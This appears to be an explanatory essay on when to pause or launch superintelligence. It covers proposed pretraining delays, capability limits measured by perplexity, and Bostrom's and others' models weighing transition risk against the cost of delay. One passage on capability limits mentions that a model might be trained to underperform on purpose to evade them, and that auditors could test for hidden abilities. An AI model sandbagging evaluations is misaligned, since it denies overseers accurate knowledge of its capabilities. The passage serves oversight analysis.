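A rule that applies to every new model gains more time. Amodei suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland calculates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

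Two or three days of delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks well. Better security might prevent a rival from stealing the model, which would preserve far more of Anthropic's lead than it loses through the delay. The estimate excludes this benefit and the practice Anthropic gets in slowing down.

These pauses do not test the argument about overhang, because each was short and affected only one company, and in Anthropic's case research continued. They are better evidence that companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily, which seemed doubtful when Altman wrote his post. But companies have accepted only short delays so far, and one that stopped for a year would probably fall behind its competitors.

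Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much more is necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland doubts that one or two more years would be enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe. He and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a much longer slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as the American lead allowed.

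### Limits on capability

Also on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. A slowdown would therefore end in steps, which should make a sudden jump less likely.

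OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity.

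Perplexity is easy to calculate and keeps falling as models improve, whereas an ordinary test stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

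Kaplan's criticism is similar to the reason Anthropic's own delay gains so little. Perplexity and the pretraining delay both mainly concern the first stage of training, while much of the progress now comes from other work. The AI Futures Project suggests using a broader measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept secret so that companies cannot prepare for them. A company might still train its model to do badly on purpose. Auditors could check for this by training the model on the same tasks to see whether hidden abilities appear, but they would need access to unreleased models.

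## Models of the best date for superintelligence, 2003 to 2026

Delay has a downside even if nothing goes wrong during it, because people have to wait for the benefits. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss from delaying the technology humanity would need to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

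This looks like an argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of those lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, one percentage point of extra survival is worth a delay of

1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10 million years

On the impersonal view, then, even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes survival slightly more likely.

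Speed matters much more on the person-affecting view, which holds that extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people who already exist. Advanced technology might give some of them extremely long lives, but only if it arrives before they die. Bostrom thought the chance of this was at least 1%, because technological forecasts are too unreliable to rule it out. Someone who holds the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk that existing people will die of old age against the risk that they will die in a catastrophe.

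### A minimal model

A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes in his 2026 paper on timing, turns this balance into a simple rule. Let *m* be the background hazard per year and *p* the transition risk if someone launched superintelligence today. Safety research reduces the transition risk at a rate of *g* per year. After a wait of *T* years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

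e^(−mT) × (1 − pe^(−gT))

To find the best *T*, suppose the transition risk has fallen to *R* and consider waiting slightly longer. Over a short period, safety research reduces the risk at a rate of *gR* per year. The background hazard meanwhile reduces the chance of success at a rate of *m*(1 − *R*), because a death during the wait makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. Waiting is worthwhile until the two are equal:

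gR = m(1 − R), so R = m / (m + g)

The time this takes is

T = ln(p(m + g) / m) / g

If *p* is already below m/(m + g), the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 20% and *g* is 10% a year. On the person-affecting view, *m* is the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year. The rule is then to launch when the risk has fallen to

0.025 / 0.125 = 20%

It is already there, so the best wait is zero. On the impersonal view, *m* includes only the risk of extinction from other causes, say 0.1% a year. The risk should then fall to 0.001 / 0.101, or about 1%, before anyone launches:

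T = ln(0.2 × 0.101 / 0.001) / 0.1 ≈ 30 years

Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. It lowers the average living person's chance from 80% to 47%, because more than half of the people alive today would die during the wait.

On the impersonal view, the best wait is longest when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate. The best wait is about nine years if research cuts the risk by 50% a year, and 79 years if it cuts the risk by 1% a year. At 0.1% a year, the best wait is zero, because safety improves too slowly to make up for the background hazard.

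### How the setting changes the best date

Competition and spare hardware affect *p* and *g*, while other technologies affect *m*. The table gives the best wait when one number changes at a time:

| Setting | View | p | g | m | Launch when risk is | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Person-affecting | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 20% | None |
| Original example | Impersonal | 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
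| A race makes AI more dangerous | Person-affecting | 30% | 10% | 2.5% | 20% | 4 years |
| An overhang offsets some safety progress | Impersonal | 20% | 6% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 42 years |
| Medicine halves the death rate | Person-affecting | 20% | 10% | 1.25% | 11% | 6 years |
| New weapons raise the extinction risk | Impersonal | 20% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 8 years |

In the overhang example, safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 10% a year, but the growing stock of unused chips raises it at 4% a year. If the chips raised it at 10% a year or more, waiting would never help.

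A race makes the best wait longer but also harder to carry out. For example, a developer might want to wait 30 years but expect a careless rival to launch in two. Launching just before the rival would reduce the risk only from 20% to about 16%. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard investment theory recommends delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are both speeding up. Tan models their behavior as a preemption game, in which each side has a reason to move first.

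A government may also use a higher *m* than humanity as a whole should, because it counts threats to its own survival. If its *m* is 2.5% and the transition risk is 25%, it would wait about two years, until the risk reached 20%. If researchers published a technique that immediately cut the risk to 19%, the government would launch at once. The technique removes six percentage points of risk, but the risk at launch falls by only one point because the government launches about two years earlier.

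### How much risk is worth taking

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to having risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will eventually die of the disease. Russian roulette is a poor comparison because a person who refuses to play avoids the danger.

The paper starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. This would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

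(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom has since stressed that 97% is the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, and that this does not make such a risk acceptable.

The second model allows a delay. It is similar to Binder's, but it counts the years people live before the launch and the small death rate that remains afterward. If *m₀* and *m₁* are the death rates before and after, and safety research reduces the transition risk at rate *r*, the best wait is

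T = ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)) / r

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper gives 14 years for the case with the slowest progress and a 95% risk. A reader recalculated the table and found that the figure should be 31 years, which the formula confirms.

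Most of these waits are shorter than 15 years, even when AI is very dangerous at first, and the risk is often still high when they end. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Starting at a risk of 95% rather than 20% makes the wait longer but doesn't change that threshold.

Bostrom then adds three complications. A 3% discount rate means that a year of life ten years from now counts about a quarter less than one today. Life after superintelligence might be twice as good as life before it. And people may value extra years less when they already have many, which is why few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The next table adds these one after another, with safety improving by 10% a year:

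| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Make later life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Value extra years less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never. At 3%, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking therefore falls from 97% to

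1 − 18.2 / 32.6 ≈ 44%

However good life after superintelligence might be, it can't justify every level of risk, because a larger benefit also makes it more important that the launch succeeds. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if the benefit is unlimited.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the minimal model with *p* at 20% and *g* at 10%, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait about three and a half years, while someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, even if the risk were 50%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favors an earlier date. The opposite follows if a person gains little from living much past 70, since the old would then have less to gain and the young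 would have more to lose. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people usually want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may progress faster at some stages than at others. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

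One of the paper's schedules assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. Starting from 20%, the risk after 1.3 years is

20% × 0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 10.5%

Five more years reduce the risk only to about 8%, while about 12% of people alive at the start would die in that time. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years. It is less than four months if the initial risk is 5%, and a little over six years if the initial risk is 80%.

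Bostrom also asks whether people should try to reach AGI sooner. Suppose it would normally take five years, during which safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan in the model is to get AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, with a risk of 10.5%. Without the acceleration, the best launch would come after about 5.8 years, with a risk of 9.4%, so the extra four and a half years would reduce the risk by only about one percentage point. At an initial risk of 80%, speeding up is no longer worthwhile.

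Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The strategy depends on the person-affecting view as well as on the schedule. If we use the same schedule but count only extinction, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to about 33. There is also no reason to hurry toward AGI, because each year of early safety research removes more risk than the background hazard adds.

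Hurrying is also riskier if the pause might not happen. In the example, a developer who launches without pausing runs the full 20% risk if they reach AGI immediately, but about 15.5% if they take five years. Anyone who proposes speeding up now and pausing later therefore needs some reason to believe that the leader will still have time to pause.

Other technologies also change how long the best pause is. If the death rate doubles when AGI becomes available, perhaps because weaker AI has spread new weapons, the best pause in the example falls from 1.3 years to less than seven months. If the death rate instead falls to 0.07% a year, the best pause stays at 1.3 years with a 3% discount rate but rises to about five years with a 1.5% rate.

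The periodic safety tests in Bostrom's model mostly identify extremely dangerous systems, and they can make the launch date earlier or later. On the schedule above, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the five middle years is 10% a year instead of 5%, the tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. By the model's standard, the tests are still an improvement in this case because people reach the benefits sooner.

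### How a pause can fail

These calculations assume someone can choose the date. Bostrom warns that a real attempt to delay AI could make matters worse even when the ideal delay would help. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later. Regulators may create paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the danger. Development may move to secret programs or less cooperative countries, and governments may accuse each other of cheating. A recession during the pause could make people more hostile to one another, and a system strong enough to enforce the pause could become a tool of totalitarian government.

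Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on precautions. This needs no new enforcement system, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are only months apart, so the pause may be too short. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries a greater risk that AI work moves to the military. An international ban could prevent that, but it would leave no country where development could continue if the ban lasted too long.

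A temporary pause might become permanent because each generation of leaders has its own reasons to put off the launch. In the minimal model, a 30-year delay raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%. If never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 17%. Many people would consider a permanent pause far less bad than extinction, so they should accept a higher chance of one.

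A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that many of these problems, including intense competition between countries, exist without a pause. The commenter also thought governments would probably end a real pause when they agreed it was safe to continue, not on a fixed date. Bostrom's list shows that a pause can backfire, but it gives no probabilities, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular proposal would do more harm than good.

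### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Most of the criticism concerns the person-affecting view. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want many things besides years of good life, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality.

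Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated and more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also thinks governments act more as if they were trying to benefit their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. People who care about their families may want a later date for their children's sake or an earlier one for their aging parents' sake.

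Another reader tested how much the results change if people care a little about future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people would give up 10% of that, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the transition risk from about 19% to about 6%. Anyone who gives future generations even this much weight should reject the shortest waits in Bostrom's tables.

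The same reader pointed out that Bostrom's formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people. Most people would find the plan horrifying, yet the gamble is worse for future generations because humanity would probably end. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people in a lottery may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to allowing technological progress, and that the lottery would also produce extremely unequal outcomes.

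The models assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking would be 77% by Bostrom's first formula. But for the other 90% of people, who would gain no extra years, any risk would be a loss. A few readers also objected that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as a small group using AI to dominate everyone else permanently.

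The simpler models assume a constant rate of safety progress, which is a weakness. Bostrom addresses this by letting the rate change over time, but those rates are assumptions too, and no one has measured how quickly research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The recommended wait gets shorter over time if research is making progress. When the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years a year later. One reader worried that a model that gives a three-year wait would give another three years whenever someone ran it again, but this happens only if the expected progress never arrives and people go on expecting it.

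Ordinary medicine might also extend lives while people wait for superintelligence. Bostrom's tables include cases where the death rate falls, but one reader complained that he never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait, but noted that it has been slow so far. AI weaker than superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible.

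Cryonics, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would have a similar effect. If it saved half of those who died during the wait, the effective death rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%, and the best wait in the minimal model would rise from zero to about six years. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, but almost no one uses them.

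### Economic growth against existential risk

In 2024 the economist Chad Jones asked how long people should use AI that makes them richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A simple example shows why the answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose AI increases everyone's consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People can stop using it at any time, after which their consumption stays constant and the danger ends. They should continue until a year of life is worth

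10% / 1% = 10 times a year's consumption

Suppose a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, this multiple rises by one for every ten years of growth. People should then use AI for 40 years, become about 55 times as rich and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling and the remaining gap is proportional to 1 divided by consumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

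As Bostrom notes, Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because richer people gain far more from extra years of life than from extra consumption. Bostrom's own results favor an early launch largely because he counts those extra years.

Jones mainly asks when to stop using a dangerous AI, while Bostrom asks when to start using one that people are making safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds pauses for safety work to Jones's model. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code sometimes missed the best pause. The corrected results show that pausing is best in some cases.

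Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an argument for speed that works even on the impersonal view. They assume that humanity is in a "time of perils," with technology dangerous enough to destroy civilization but not yet good enough to protect it. If the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels. Suppose, for illustration, that this period would take 100 years at the current pace, with a hazard of 0.2% a year. The total risk would be about 18% at that pace and about 10% at twice the speed.

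Stopping would be the worst choice in this example, because humanity would remain exposed to the hazard forever. But the argument applies only to background hazard. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when it first appears, going faster does not change the total risk. If slower progress gives safety research time to reduce that risk, as in Binder's model, a delay can be safer. The case for speeding up is therefore stronger when the main danger is existing weapons than when it is superintelligence.

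### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

All the models of waiting need a value for *g*, the speed at which safety research reduces the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise without knowing *g*. The regulator wants to keep the risk below a fixed monthly limit and AI development no more than a year behind schedule, because a rival might catch up.

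Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the danger from simply running the final model would be about 57 times the monthly limit. Researchers would therefore have to halve it almost six times:

log₂(57) ≈ 5.8

At the productivity Gan infers from the scenario, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the company spends all its computing power on safety. At that rate, the work would take about 17 months, within the 30 months the regulator allows. If safety research were only half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months, and no policy would allow both promises to be kept. Both can be kept only if productivity is at least 57% of Gan's estimate.

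Gan finds a simple plan that works at 69% or more. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, that development needs only one eighth of the total instead of one half, and the rest can go to more safety research. At the 69% level, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. At Gan's full estimate, the version of the plan with the smallest loss needs only seven and a half months of initial safety work, and customers lose 4.1%.

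These percentages are only as reliable as the scenario, but the relation between safety productivity and time applies more generally. Keeping risk below a strict limit requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge, so the less time researchers have before a deadline, the faster they must produce it.

Gan's plan pauses at the beginning, whereas Bostrom prefers a pause near the end. In Gan's main scenario, what researchers learn from an early model protects equally well against the dangers of later ones, and waiting with a weak model adds little risk. Bostrom expects research to become much more productive once the final system exists, and his models include no danger from that system until its launch. An early pause is better if most safety knowledge carries over from weaker models, while a late pause is better if researchers can learn the most important things only from the final system and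 can contain it while they study it.
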